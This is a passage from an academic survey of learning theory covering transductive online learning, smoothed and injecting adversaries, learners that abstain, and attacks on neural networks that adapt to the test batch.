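The proof of the matching upper bound uses a class in which easy labels carry a lot of information. They explain the idea with two ways of writing the number 53. In binary it is 110101, and someone guessing the digits one at a time may get all six wrong. It can also be written as a string of 64 digits with a single 1 in the position that stands for 53. Someone who always guesses 0 then learns the number with only one mistake. In their class, each rule assigns the examples along its own path through the tree the labels that path requires.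 Its other labels are mostly 0, with rare 1s placed at random. The learner can usually predict 0 away from the path, and the labels it sees there narrow down which rule is correct before it has to predict many of the difficult examples.

### More than two labels

With unlimited possible labels, the learner can't rely on counting labellings. For example, the rules "always 1", "always 2", "always 3" and so on label a single example in infinitely many ways, but a learner makes at most one mistake because the first label identifies the rule.

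Hanneke, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, replaced the VC dimension with D, the depth of the deepest shattered tree in which all nodes on the same level hold the same example and the two branches at each node carry different labels. Such a tree matches the transductive game, where the adversary has committed to the example in each round but not to its label. With two labels, D equals the VC dimension. The number of mistakes still has the same three possible growth rates, but a different tree-based quantity determines when it stays constant. In agnostic problems, the optimal regret is between √(DT/8) and √(DT)·log(eT/D).

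All these bounds have to hold for every list at once. In *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, Hanneke and Wang (2026) require only that the mistakes grow slowly on each infinite list, with constants that may depend on the list and its labels. This weaker requirement can make a class much easier to learn. Suppose the rules are divided into groups, where the rules in group k label k particular points in every possible way and label everything else 0. The VC dimension is infinite, and an adversary that chooses a large enough group can force a mistake in every round. But if the correct rule is in group k, a learner that predicts 0 at every new point makes at most k mistakes, however long the list is.

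Hanneke and Wang proved that the number of mistakes again stays constant, grows like log T, or grows in proportion to T. They had to change the definition of the trees, because a learner that can see the whole list may learn about the adversary's path from labels elsewhere in the tree. In 2023, Hanneke, Moran and Shafer had given an extreme example, a class with infinite Littlestone dimension in which every label includes the name of the rule that produced it, so one label is enough to identify the rule. The new definition prevents this by requiring all rules below a node to agree on every example earlier in the list. For classes that can be learned in this sense, agnostic regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Wang also determined which classes can be learned when the learner knows only the random process that generates the examples.

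### Computing the predictions

A learner can't always store every labelling, since with d = 10 and 1,000 examples there may be up to 2 × 10^24. In *From Batch to Transductive Online Learning* (2005), Kakade and Kalai showed how to convert an efficient learner for independent examples into an efficient transductive one. The converted learner's regret was of order T^(3/4), and they left open whether an efficient method could reach √T.

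Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir (2013), in *Efficient Transductive Online Learning via Randomized Rounding*, achieved √T with *random playout*, in which the learner does the following in each round:

1. It fills in all the future labels by tossing coins.
2. It uses an ERM oracle to find the fewest mistakes that any rule would make on the whole list if the current label were 0, and again if it were 1.
3. It predicts the label with the lower count, or tosses a coin if the counts are equal.

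Suppose the list is 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and the learner is about to predict the first label. If its coin tosses label both later examples 1, some threshold fits all three labels when 0.5 is labeled 1, but the best threshold makes one mistake when 0.5 is labeled 0. The learner therefore predicts 1. If the tosses label 0.2 as 0 and 0.8 as 1, some threshold fits perfectly whichever label 0.5 gets, so the learner guesses.

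The expected regret is at most what it would be if every true label were a coin toss. No learner can guarantee less, because every prediction has the same expected error on a coin toss. For thresholds and 1,000 distinct examples, the optimal regret is therefore about 25, as found earlier for points fixed before any coin toss. This is less than half the bound of 59 for multiplicative weights, and random playout achieves it with only 2,000 oracle calls.

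Those calls may themselves take a lot of computation. No rule is likely to fit the invented labels, so the oracle has to solve an agnostic problem even if the true labels are realizable, which is intractable for many classes. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir also extended the method to other measures of loss. That version averages many oracle answers in each round, and they do not claim it is practical.

In realizable problems, the halving algorithm makes at most log₂N mistakes, far fewer than √T when the class is small. To run it, the learner must find all the labellings. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* shows that the learner can find them before play starts, using on the order of T^(d+1) calls to an oracle that determines whether any rule fits a dataset perfectly. For thresholds and 1,000 examples, that is about a million calls. Without the list, no finite number of ERM calls could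 remove the exponential dependence on L.

Some classes need far fewer calls. If the learner knows that the rules are thresholds along some ordering of the examples, but doesn't know the ordering, a randomized method can keep both ERM calls and mistakes on the order of log T. With the weaker oracle, however, the number of calls must grow in proportion to T, or the learner may err in a constant fraction of the rounds.

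Finding all the labellings is impractical when d is large. Wu (2026), in *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning*, proved that for some classes with N labellings, any learner that makes only polynomially many ERM calls must make on the order of √(T·log N) mistakes. With a million examples and 2^1,000 labellings, halving makes at most 1,000 mistakes, while √(T·log N) is about 31,600, ignoring constants. Random playout achieves this rate in agnostic problems, so for these classes such a learner gains almost nothing from knowing that some rule is perfect.

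Wu's construction divides the list into stretches. The rules that matter in a later stretch all agree with the correct labels in the earlier stretches and are hidden among decoys. During the earlier stretches, almost every oracle call returns a decoy, so the learner starts each new stretch with no useful information about it. The AI model GPT-6.2 Astra developed the proof of this lower bound, and Wu verified it.

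### When the future examples are only predicted

A learner may have a forecast of future examples instead of an exact list. Raman, Xie and Zhou (2025), in *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression*, give the example of a building manager who estimates each day's energy use from the temperature and the number of occupants. The manager can predict both imperfectly from weather forecasts and room bookings.

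In regression with labels between 0 and 1, where the loss is the distance between the prediction and the label, the *fat-shattering dimension* replaces the VC dimension. It measures at how many points the functions in a class can take values above or below chosen levels in every combination, by at least a given margin. If the learner knows the examples exactly, a class is learnable if and only if this dimension is finite at every positive margin.

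One such class contains the functions whose total rise and fall is at most V. It includes thresholds when V is at least 1, since a threshold rises once, from 0 to 1. The binary-search attack therefore makes the class unlearnable when the examples are unknown, but a learner given the exact list in advance has regret of about √(VT).

With a forecast, the regret depends on how often the next example differs from the predicted one. The predictor may revise its forecast after every round. If it makes k errors in T rounds, the bound is roughly what the learner would get by starting a new transductive game after each error. That gives k games of about T/k rounds each. If the regret in each game is of order √(T/k), the total is of order

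k·√(T/k) = √(kT).

With 1,000 errors in a million rounds, this is about 31,600, or 3% of rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 errors it is 10%.

Raman and colleagues also guarantee that, even with a bad forecast, the regret is no worse than the best achievable without one. This guarantee is useful only for classes that are learnable without a forecast. Thresholds are not, because their regret without a forecast is proportional to T.

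Exact forecasts are unlikely for quantities such as temperature, so a second bound counts only errors larger than some tolerance ε. Ignoring the smaller errors adds at most ε·K·T to the regret, where K is the steepest slope of any function in the class. This bound helps with gradual functions but not with thresholds, whose jump has no finite slope. If the cut-off is 0.5, a forecast of 0.49 for an example at 0.51 puts the example on the wrong side.

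Both bounds assume that the source of the examples is predictable, which an adversary can prevent. In the binary-search attack, the next midpoint depends on a coin toss not yet revealed to the predictor. Even a predictor designed for this attack therefore mispredicts about half of the examples, and with k = T/2 the regret bound is again proportional to T.

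## Adversaries of limited power

The binary-search attack needs an adversary that can place each example inside an ever smaller interval. Few sources of data allow that much precision. In several models, the adversary can react to the learner but has limited precision in choosing examples, and in most of these models a finite VC dimension is again enough for learning.

### Examples with some randomness left in them

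A *smoothed adversary* picks a probability distribution p in each round, and chance draws the example from it. The adversary can base p on everything that has happened so far. Its only restriction is that no region A may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed *base distribution* μ:

p(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ.

If σ = 1, every p must equal μ, so the examples are independent. As σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. The labels are unrestricted, so the model covers the agnostic case.

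Spielman and Teng invented smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, although contrived inputs make it exponentially slow. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari's *Online Learning* (2011) brought the idea to online prediction and proved that thresholds become learnable. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, extended this to every class of finite VC dimension. The regret is of order

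√(dT log(1/σ)),

up to factors logarithmic in T, and for some classes no learner can do better.

Suppose μ is uniform between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.01. A measuring instrument whose error is spread evenly over a range of 0.01 would satisfy this condition. An adversary may choose the true value being measured, but not the error.

If some threshold fits every label, the learner can track the interval of possible cut-offs and predict as if the cut-off were at its midpoint. Each mistake at least halves the interval. After 16 mistakes, the interval is at most 1/65,536 wide, so the adversary's next example lands in it with probability at most 100/65,536, or about 0.15%. Over 1,000 rounds, this adds at most about 1.5 mistakes on average, for a total of about 17.5, compared with 500 under the unrestricted attack.

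In the agnostic case, the learner can run multiplicative weights on ten million evenly spaced cut-offs, which keeps its regret against the best of them below 90. Any other cut-off lies in a gap between two of these and differs from the one just below it only on examples in that gap. In each round, the chance that the example falls in a given gap is at most 1 in 100,000. At most about five of the 500,000 pairs of examples are therefore expected to share a gap, so the fullest gap holds no more than about four examples on average. This brings the total regret to at most about 94.

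The adversary can still force a regret of at least 27 by treating each hundredth of the interval as a single point and running the repeated-midpoint attack on those points. Making the instrument 100 times as precise doubles log(1/σ), which raises the order of the regret by only 41%.

### Hiding the adversary's examples among independent ones

The calculation for thresholds was easy because the gaps don't overlap. In other classes, the regions where two similar rules disagree can overlap in complicated ways, and an adaptive adversary can choose its distributions with those regions in mind. The usual VC proof pairs each example with a second one drawn from the same distribution and swaps the two at random. As *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) explains, an adversary that reacts to t swaps has 2^t possible next moves, so the counting argument fails.

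Haghtalab and colleagues avoided this with a *coupling*, a way of generating two random sequences together so that they can be compared. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, gave a simpler version. In each round:

1. Draw k points independently from μ.
2. Keep each point z with probability σ·p(z)/μ(z), where p(z) and μ(z) are densities. The smoothness condition guarantees that this is at most 1.
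3. Pick one of the kept points at random as the example. If there are none, draw the example from p directly.

The example then has exactly the distribution p that the adversary chose. Each point survives step 2 with probability σ, so the chance that none does is (1 − σ)^k. For σ = 0.01 and k = 2,000, this is about 2 in a billion. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that any of the adversary's examples lies outside the two million independent draws is only about 2 in a million, so the adversary is almost always limited to selecting among those draws.

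Only the proof uses the coupling. The learner runs multiplicative weights on a finite list of rules, chosen so that every rule in H has a stand-in on the list that disagrees with it with probability at most ε under μ. A list of at most (41/ε)^d rules is enough. A rule and its stand-in can't disagree on more of the adversary's examples than they do on the two million draws, and ordinary VC theory bounds the number of disagreements on the draws. Making ε about σ/T keeps the disagreements few and adds only a logarithm of T/σ to the regret.

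### The price of computation and of not knowing μ

With d = 10, σ = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, the list could contain about 10^66 rules. Block and colleagues replaced it with a single call to an ERM oracle per round, but their regret bound is of order √(dT log T/σ), which depends on 1/σ rather than ln(1/σ). They also proved that a learner that must commit to a rule in H before seeing each example needs, in the worst case, computing time of order 1/√σ, up to logarithmic factors, to get its regret below T/200. For σ = 10^−12, that is about a million steps, while ln(1/σ) is about 28. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) reached similar results at the same time.

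In the hard case, μ is uniform over 1/σ examples. Each has probability σ, so the adversary may give any one of them probability 1, and smoothness doesn't restrict the adversary.

This gap matters most for examples with many features. If ten readings each have an independent error spread over 0.01, then σ = 10^−20. The factor √log(1/σ) is only about three times as large as for one reading, but a regret bound of √(T/σ) gives no useful guarantee until T exceeds 10^20.

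The learner also needs to know μ to build its list. Any sequence of up to 1/σ points, including a binary-search sequence, is smooth relative to the uniform distribution on those same points. Block and colleagues therefore found that a learner that doesn't know μ can have a regret of T/2 for the first 1/σ rounds. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, gave the first agnostic learner whose average regret shrinks to zero without knowing μ, but this learner was not computationally efficient.

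Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, found an efficient one. Write the labels as +1 and −1. In each round, the learner adds a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution to every past label, and asks an ERM oracle for the rule that best matches the result. Without the noise, an adversary could keep "always 0" and "always 1" nearly tied and contradict whichever was ahead. The noise makes the winner of a near-tie unpredictable. (The AI model GPT-6 Astra suggested this version of the method.)

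The learner needs one oracle call per round and doesn't have to know μ, σ or T. Its regret is of order d√(T/σ) up to logarithmic factors, which is within a factor of √d of the best possible when μ is unknown. For thresholds with σ = 0.01, the regret is about 10,000 over a million rounds, or 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Voitovych and colleagues mention text, video, robotics, financial markets and recommendation systems as sources of dependent data, but dependence alone doesn't make data smooth. A clearer case is a model that receives patients from 20 clinics, where an adversary decides which clinic sends the next patient. No clinic's distribution can exceed 20 times the average of all 20, so σ = 1/20 even if nobody knows the distributions. Someone who can choose the exact file they submit is usually not a smoothed adversary. Smoothness is also assumed later, for agents that ask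 humans for help.

### Which families of distributions allow learning

Blanchard and Kpotufe let the adversary choose its distributions from any fixed family. The strong adversary's family contains every distribution, and the IID adversary's contains only one. Whether a learner can make its average regret shrink to zero depends on both the family and the class.

Suppose each distribution in the family is uniform on one of a set of circles in the plane, all with the same centre and with radii from 0.1 to 0.4. A circle has no area, so these distributions are not smooth relative to a uniform one. Rules that split the plane along a straight line are still learnable, because a strip 0.001 wide contains at most 4.5% of any of these circles, and the adversary therefore can't keep placing examples in the narrow region where two similar lines disagree. But the binary-search attack works perfectly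 against rules that give label 1 to points beyond a certain distance from the centre. These rules are thresholds on the distance, with d = 1, and the adversary can choose the circle whose radius is the midpoint of the remaining range.

Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, determined which families allow a learner to handle every class of finite VC dimension. There must be a base distribution μ and a function ρ, with ρ(w) shrinking to zero as w does, such that

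p(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A))

for every region A and every p in the family. Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(w) = w/σ. The general condition also allows densities with infinitely high peaks. For example, the density 1/(2√x) gives a region of length w a probability of at most √w.

If a family breaks the condition, there are infinitely many disjoint regions, each with at least a fixed probability under some distribution in the family. The adversary can order these regions and run binary search on them, as with the circles. Even thresholds on a suitable ordering are then unlearnable, including in realizable problems. If the condition holds, a learner can agnostically learn every finite-VC class without knowing the family.

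### When reacting to the learner matters

Blanchard and Kpotufe use *critical regions* to describe when an adaptive adversary can prevent a given class from being learned. An example is critical at depth 1 if both labels are still possible. It is critical at depth k if, whichever label it gets, some distribution in the family then gives probability at least ε to examples that are critical at depth k − 1. The class is learnable if and only if the depth is bounded for every positive ε. When the family contains every distribution, the maximum depth is the Littlestone dimension. The same condition determines learnability in both the realizable and agnostic settings.

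An oblivious adversary can be much weaker than an adaptive one here, unlike when adversaries can choose any examples. Suppose each example is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each rule has its own infinite sequence and gives label 1 only to lists that match the start of that sequence. Each distribution in the family appends one uniformly random number to a fixed list.

If the adversary fixes its distributions in advance, the random number has zero probability of matching any given rule's sequence. Every rule therefore behaves like "always 0", and a learner that always predicts 0 has no regret by the oblivious measure, which compares it with a rule fixed beforehand. An adaptive adversary can wait to see the random number, say 0.31, and then toss a coin for the label. If the label is 1, it extends the list (0.31) in the next round. If the label is 0, it extends the old list again. Some sequence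 always fits all the labels, so the regret is T/2, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

For thresholds and other linear rules, the two adversaries can prevent learning with the same families. Blanchard and Kpotufe also found a single learner for linear rules that succeeds on every learnable family without any information about which family is in use. In realizable problems, it considers the rules consistent with the past examples. It finds the region where they all predict 0 and the region where they all predict 1, then predicts the label of the region nearer to the new point. For thresholds, this is the midpoint method from the instrument example. It is an open question whether such a learner exists for every class.

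### Correct examples added to an independent sample

Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study an adversary that inspects a dataset of n independent examples, adds any examples it likes with correct labels, and shuffles everything together. The learner receives the shuffled dataset and has to predict the label of a test example, which is drawn afresh from the original distribution and not chosen by the adversary. Data curation can work this way when a team inspects a dataset and adds accurately labelled examples in response. The next section covers a related online model in which the learner may abstain.

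The model covers only realizable problems. Larsen and colleagues compare three kinds of learner, with these expected errors, ignoring constants:

| Learner | Independent examples only | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | d·log(n/d)/n | d·log(n/d)/n, however many the adversary adds |
| Majority vote of rules fitted to large sub-samples | d/n | At least d·log(n/d)/n in some problems, after a constant number of additions |
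| One-inclusion graph | d/n | 1/4 in a problem with d = 1, after n additions |

ERM's guarantee still holds because any rule that fits the whole dataset also fits the n independent examples in it. The best voting methods normally improve on ERM because rules fitted to different sub-samples make different mistakes, which the other rules outvote, but the adversary can cause those rules to make the same mistakes.

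Suppose there are 200 equally likely examples, all with true label 0, and the sample has 1,000 draws. There is about a 74% chance that at least one example never appears. The class contains the correct rule and, for each example, many nearly identical wrong rules that give label 1 to that example only. Each sub-sample of 500 draws misses about 16 examples. A rule picked at random from those that fit the sub-sample is probably wrong on one of these 16, but rules picked for different sub-samples tend to be wrong on different examples, so their majority vote is right.

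The class also has 200 marker examples, which the original distribution never produces. The wrong rules for example 57 label marker 57 as 0 and all other markers as 1. The adversary adds four copies of marker 57 with the correct label, 0. About 94% of the sub-samples contain at least one of these copies, and a single copy eliminates the wrong rules for every other example. Nearly all of these sub-samples therefore produce a rule that is wrong on example 57, so the majority is wrong on it too.

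The adversary does more damage to the guarantee of the *one-inclusion graph* method. The proof treats each of n + 1 examples in turn as the test example and shows that at most d of these choices lead to a mistake. This requires the set of examples to stay the same for every choice, but an adversary that sees the sample would add different examples if a different one were left out. If the adversary must choose its additions without seeing the sample, the proof holds and the expected error is at most d/(n + 1). Nobody yet knows whether any learner can achieve an error of order d/n against an adversary that sees the sample first.

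ERM's protection depends on the problem being realizable. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 from 0.5 upwards, except between 0.9 and 0.95, where it is 0. The best threshold is 0.5, which errs on 5% of examples. Now suppose an adversary adds 400 correctly labelled examples from between 0.9 and 0.95 to a sample of 1,000. On the combined dataset, a threshold of 0.5 makes about 450 mistakes and a threshold of 0.95 makes about 400. ERM therefore selects 0.95, which errs on 40% of fresh examples.

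## Abstaining on examples that could come from anywhere

A learner can also handle an adversary of unlimited power if it is allowed to abstain. KWIK learners can abstain, but the strong adversary can make them say "I don't know" almost endlessly, and each one counts against them. Better guarantees are possible if abstentions count only on examples from an ordinary source, not on the adversary's own. A finite VC dimension is then often sufficient, although most of the results assume that some rule in H is always right.

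### A test batch of unknown origin

A model trained on lung scans from before 2019 has no cases of COVID-19 in its training data, and people who post explicit images keep altering them to get past filters. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses these examples to motivate the following game.

1. A distribution P produces n labelled training examples, and the learner fits a rule h to them.
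2. P produces n more examples, without labels, as a test batch.
3. The adversary, who knows h and everything else so far, replaces as many of the test examples as it likes with any others.
4. The learner sees the altered batch, still without labels, and chooses which examples to reject. It uses h to label the rest.

One rule in H correctly labels every example, including the adversary's. The learner should make few mistakes on the altered batch and reject few of the original examples from step 2. It never sees a test label, unlike in the earlier transductive game.

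The learner must be able to reject examples, and it must see the whole batch before deciding which ones to reject. If P always produces the same example, the learner has no information about any other and has to reject those it can't predict. If it had to judge each example separately, the adversary could find one accepted example that h gets wrong and fill the batch with copies of it.

### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

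Goldwasser and colleagues call their algorithm Rejectron. It works as follows, for a chosen error level ε.

1. Fit h to the training examples with an ERM oracle.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test examples not yet rejected.
3. If the two rules disagree on more than a fraction ε of the batch, reject every example on which they disagree and return to step 2.
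4. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that remains.

Step 2 takes one call to the ERM oracle. The learner gives the oracle n + 1 copies of each training example with h's label, and one copy of each remaining test example with the opposite label. Each pass through step 3 rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε passes.

Suppose each rule gives label 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it, so d = 2. All 1,000 training readings have label 0, and h is the rule "always 0". The true interval may still lie in a gap between two neighbouring training readings. The adversary puts 80 of the 1,000 test readings in one gap, 70 in another and at most 10 in any other. With ε = 0.05, Rejectron then does the following.

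| Pass | Largest disagreement with h | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8%, in the gap with 80 readings | Reject that gap |
| 2 | 7%, in the gap with 70 readings | Reject that gap |
| 3 | At most 1% | Stop and label the rest 0 |

The learner makes no mistakes if the true interval is in a rejected gap, and at most 10 if it is in any other gap. It also rejects few ordinary readings, because a gap between neighbouring training readings contains about 0.1% of P on average and usually less than 1%. The adversary can't cause many mistakes by concentrating its examples, because Rejectron then rejects them, or by spreading them out, because few then fall where h is wrong.

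### The guarantee and its limit

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the altered batch that the learner gets wrong and the share of the original batch that it rejects are both at most

ε* = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

For intervals and 95% confidence, this is 7.6% with 10,000 training examples and 0.9% with a million.

The bound on mistakes holds for every batch. The correct rule agrees with h on all the training examples, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted examples, Rejectron would find a disagreement at least that large and continue.

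The bound on rejections uses the fact that Rejectron never rejects a training example. The n training examples and n original test examples come from the same distribution, so chance alone decides which of the 2n are in the test group. If a region contains s of these examples, the probability that all s are in the test group is at most 1/2^s. The region that Rejectron rejects depends on h and fewer than 1/ε other rules, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma each of these can label the 2n examples in at most (2n)^d ways. The adversary can influence which region Rejectron picks, but it can't add to the possible labelings, because the 2n examples are drawn before it acts.

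These shares shrink like √(d/n), whereas the error in an ordinary realizable problem shrinks like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable. For example, suppose P is uniform over 10,000 points, and the correct rule gives label 1 to only one of the first 100. A training sample of 1,250 draws misses about 88 of those 100 points. The adversary spreads the test batch evenly over the 100. If the learner rejects the 88 unseen points, it rejects 0.88% of P. If it labels them all 0, it has an 88% chance of mislabeling 1% of the batch, for an expected error of 0.88%. Both figures are well above d/n, which is 0.08% here.

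No such bound limits how much of the altered batch the learner rejects. If the adversary replaces 30% of the examples, the learner may reject all of those and up to ε* more. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore warn against using the method to avoid collecting representative data. The system could deny service to a group of people missing from the training set.

### What false labels cost

The agnostic version requires some rule in H to have an error of at most η on both the training distribution and the test distribution, which may otherwise differ in any way. The learner also has to know η. It uses η to relax step 2, so that a candidate rule may disagree with h on some training examples. Ignoring terms that vanish as n grows, the guarantee is

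- an error on the test distribution of at most 2√(2η) + 2η, and
- a rejection rate on the training distribution of at most 4√(2η).

For η = 0.01, these bounds are 30% and 57%. They fall to 2.8% and 5.7% only when η is 0.0001. With independent examples from a single distribution, an agnostic learner's error would approach 1% for η = 0.01, with no rejections.

Part of this penalty comes from loose constants, but no method can avoid the square root. Suppose ten points each have a probability of 1% in training, an eleventh has the other 90%, and every training label is 0. One rule gives label 1 to a secretly chosen point among the ten, so it errs on 1% of training examples. The test examples are spread evenly over the ten points, and this rule labels them all correctly. No amount of training data reveals which point was chosen. A learner that rejects all ten points rejects 10% of ordinary examples,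 and one that labels them all 0 is wrong on 10% of test examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some problems the error and rejection rates must add up to at least √(η/8).

A milder kind of noise does much less damage. Suppose a rule in H gives the correct labels, but each label is flipped at random with a probability below some limit under 1/2. The learner can then fit a rule to a separate sample and use it to correct the n training labels, so that Rejectron's realizable guarantee applies. The separate sample must have on the order of d·n² examples.

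### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the idea on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Each of their two test batches had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. In the adversarial batch, the other half came from eight images, one per letter, that a classifier had got wrong. The adversary made 3,000 copies of each and changed one pixel slightly in every copy. In the second batch, the other half was capital letters.

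The experiments used a simplified form of URejectron, which needs no labels to decide what to reject. The full method looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training examples but disagree on many test examples. The simplified one trains a single model to tell training images from test images, and rejects those that look most like test images. With a suitable cut-off, it had low error on each test batch and rejected few ordinary letters.

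For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to reject uncertain images but processes each one without using the rest of the batch. Its error was 0.81% on the batch with capitals and 76.78% on the adversarial batch. The theory predicts this weakness to repeated copies for any method that handles each image separately. The experiment was small, though, and its adversary didn't try to get past URejectron.

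### Adversarial examples in a stream

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a setting where, in each round, an adversary either lets the learner receive an independent draw from a distribution D or injects an example of its choice. The learner predicts or abstains, then sees the correct label. The adversary can inject any number of examples, and the learner never finds out which ones were injected. The learner's total error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on draws from D.

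For thresholds, the learner never makes a mistake if it abstains whenever the surviving rules disagree. A fresh draw from D can fall in the disagreement region only if it is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier draw on the same side. After n draws, the chance of this is at most about 2/n, so the learner abstains on at most about 15 of the first 1,000 draws. Injected examples can only shrink the region. If the adversary runs the binary-search attack, the learner abstains throughout, without penalty.

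This strategy fails for intervals. Until the learner has seen a label of 1, any new point might be inside the true interval, so the learner would abstain on every new example. It does better by predicting 0 and accepting an occasional mistake, because a mistake reveals a point inside the interval.

### Abstaining when both labels leave too much open

Goel and colleagues turn this idea into a general algorithm for a learner that knows D. Let ρ_k be the probability that the surviving rules can label k fresh draws from D in every possible way, so ρ_1 is the probability of the disagreement region. The learner starts with k = d and does the following in each round.

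1. Compute what ρ_k would become if the current example had label 1, and again if it had label 0.
2. If both values are at least 0.6 times the present ρ_k, abstain. Otherwise predict the label with the larger value.
3. When the label arrives, discard the rules that contradict it. If ρ_k is now at most 1/T^k, lower k by one.

Once k reaches 0, the learner abstains whenever the surviving rules disagree.

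Let the hypotheses be intervals and D be uniform between 0 and 1. At first ρ₂ = 1, because intervals can label any two distinct points in every way. Suppose the first example is 0.1. If its label is 0, the surviving intervals can label two fresh draws in every way only if both draws fall on the same side of 0.1, which has probability 0.82. If its label is 1, every surviving interval contains 0.1, so the draws must fall on opposite sides, which has probability 0.18. The learner predicts 0, and if that is wrong, ρ₂ drops from 1 to 0.18.

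Every mistake at level k multiplies ρ_k by less than 0.6. This can happen only about 2k·ln T times before ρ_k falls to 1/T^k, so the total over all levels is at most on the order of d² log T mistakes.

The learner also rarely abstains on draws from D. Suppose both labels for the current example would keep ρ_k above 0.6 of its present value. Then, with probability at least 0.2·ρ_k, the surviving rules consistent with either label can label the same k fresh draws in every way. The surviving rules can therefore label those draws and the current example, k + 1 points in total, in every way. But the learner moved down to level k only once ρ_(k+1) was tiny, so it abstains on a draw from D with probability at most 5ρ_(k+1)/ρ_k, which is at most 5/T. Over the whole game, the expected number of such abstentions is at most 6d.

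For intervals and a million rounds, these bounds are about 80 mistakes and 12 abstentions, however many examples the adversary injects. The guarantee still holds if the learner sees no label when it abstains.

Even when the learner knows D, the finite list of stand-in rules that works against a smoothed adversary fails here, because this adversary can inject examples on which a rule and its stand-in disagree.

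### Noisy labels in the stream

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, the master's thesis cited earlier for the CAL algorithm, corrects inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and extends their game to random labels. The adversary still chooses examples freely, but an injected example gets its label at random, with the same probabilities as any other example at that point, so the adversary can't falsify labels. Repeating one example many times even helps the learner find the more likely label there.

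The main difficulty is deciding when to discard a rule, because a single contrary label no longer proves the rule wrong. The thesis gives a learner for thresholds when every label has the same chance of being flipped, and proves bounds on its mistakes and abstentions. This is far from a full agnostic guarantee, which would have to cover classes other than thresholds, as well as labels that no threshold fits well.

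### When the learner doesn't know the distribution

To compute ρ_k, the learner needs very detailed knowledge of D. Without it, Goel and colleagues could handle only classes with d = 1 and axis-aligned boxes, and the total error grew like √T instead of log T. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that this gap is unavoidable when the learner lacks that knowledge.

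For a game of a million rounds, their adversary uses a tree in which each node has 1,000 children. Each rule gives label 1 to the nodes on one path down the tree and 0 to all others, so d = 1. The adversary divides the game into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In each block, the examples are random children of the current node on the correct path, and only one of that node's 1,000 children has label 1. One block, chosen at random, contains the true draws from D, and the adversary injects the examples in all the others.

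The stream looks the same whichever block is the true one, so an abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting. Predicting 0 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, unless the node with label 1 has already appeared in that block. Even by the end of a block, there is about a 37% chance that this node hasn't appeared. The learner's expected error is therefore at least about 370. If the learner knew D, it could recognise the true block, and the earlier bounds would limit its expected error to about 34.

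Edelman and Goel also give a learner for straight-line rules in the plane with a total error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. It predicts only when a small set of earlier examples ensures that a mistake would be informative. Earlier research showed that an adversary who adds correctly labelled training examples can prevent reliable learning of these rules if the learner is not allowed to abstain. Such an attack needs many added examples to cause one mistake on a chosen target, so it barely changes the total error in the stream game, provided the learner handles the added examples safely.

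Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, cover every class of finite VC dimension d, but only against an oblivious adversary. Their method, AbstainBoost, combines many weak learners. Over T rounds, for any α between 0 and 1/3, it makes at most on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²·T^(1−α)·(log T)^(5/3) wrongful abstentions. With α = 1/4, both bounds grow like T^(3/4), ignoring other factors. At that α, even with d = 1 and ignoring the constant, the bound on abstentions exceeds the number of rounds until T reaches about 500 million.

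Some trade-off between the two kinds of error is unavoidable. Yu and Blanchard prove that for some class with d = 1, and for every α between 0 and 1, any learner must risk either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions. Goel and colleagues' method for such classes matches this bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. For larger d, the best trade-off is unknown. AbstainBoost also works against adaptive adversaries for linear rules in any number of dimensions, but nobody has shown whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against them.

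### Attacks on neural networks that adapt to the test batch

Several groups have tried to protect neural networks by updating them on the test batch before they classify it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, found that much of the protection disappeared when the attacker took the update into account by simulating the defence. Earlier tests had mostly attacked the original network and then checked whether the attack also fooled the updated one.

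1. It alters the test images slightly to fool the original network.
2. It runs the defence on the altered images to obtain an updated network.
3. It alters the images again, this time to fool all the networks obtained so far.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then submits the batch that did the most damage.

The attacker knows the defence but not the random choices the defender will make. The method works because images that fool several related networks often fool the next one too.

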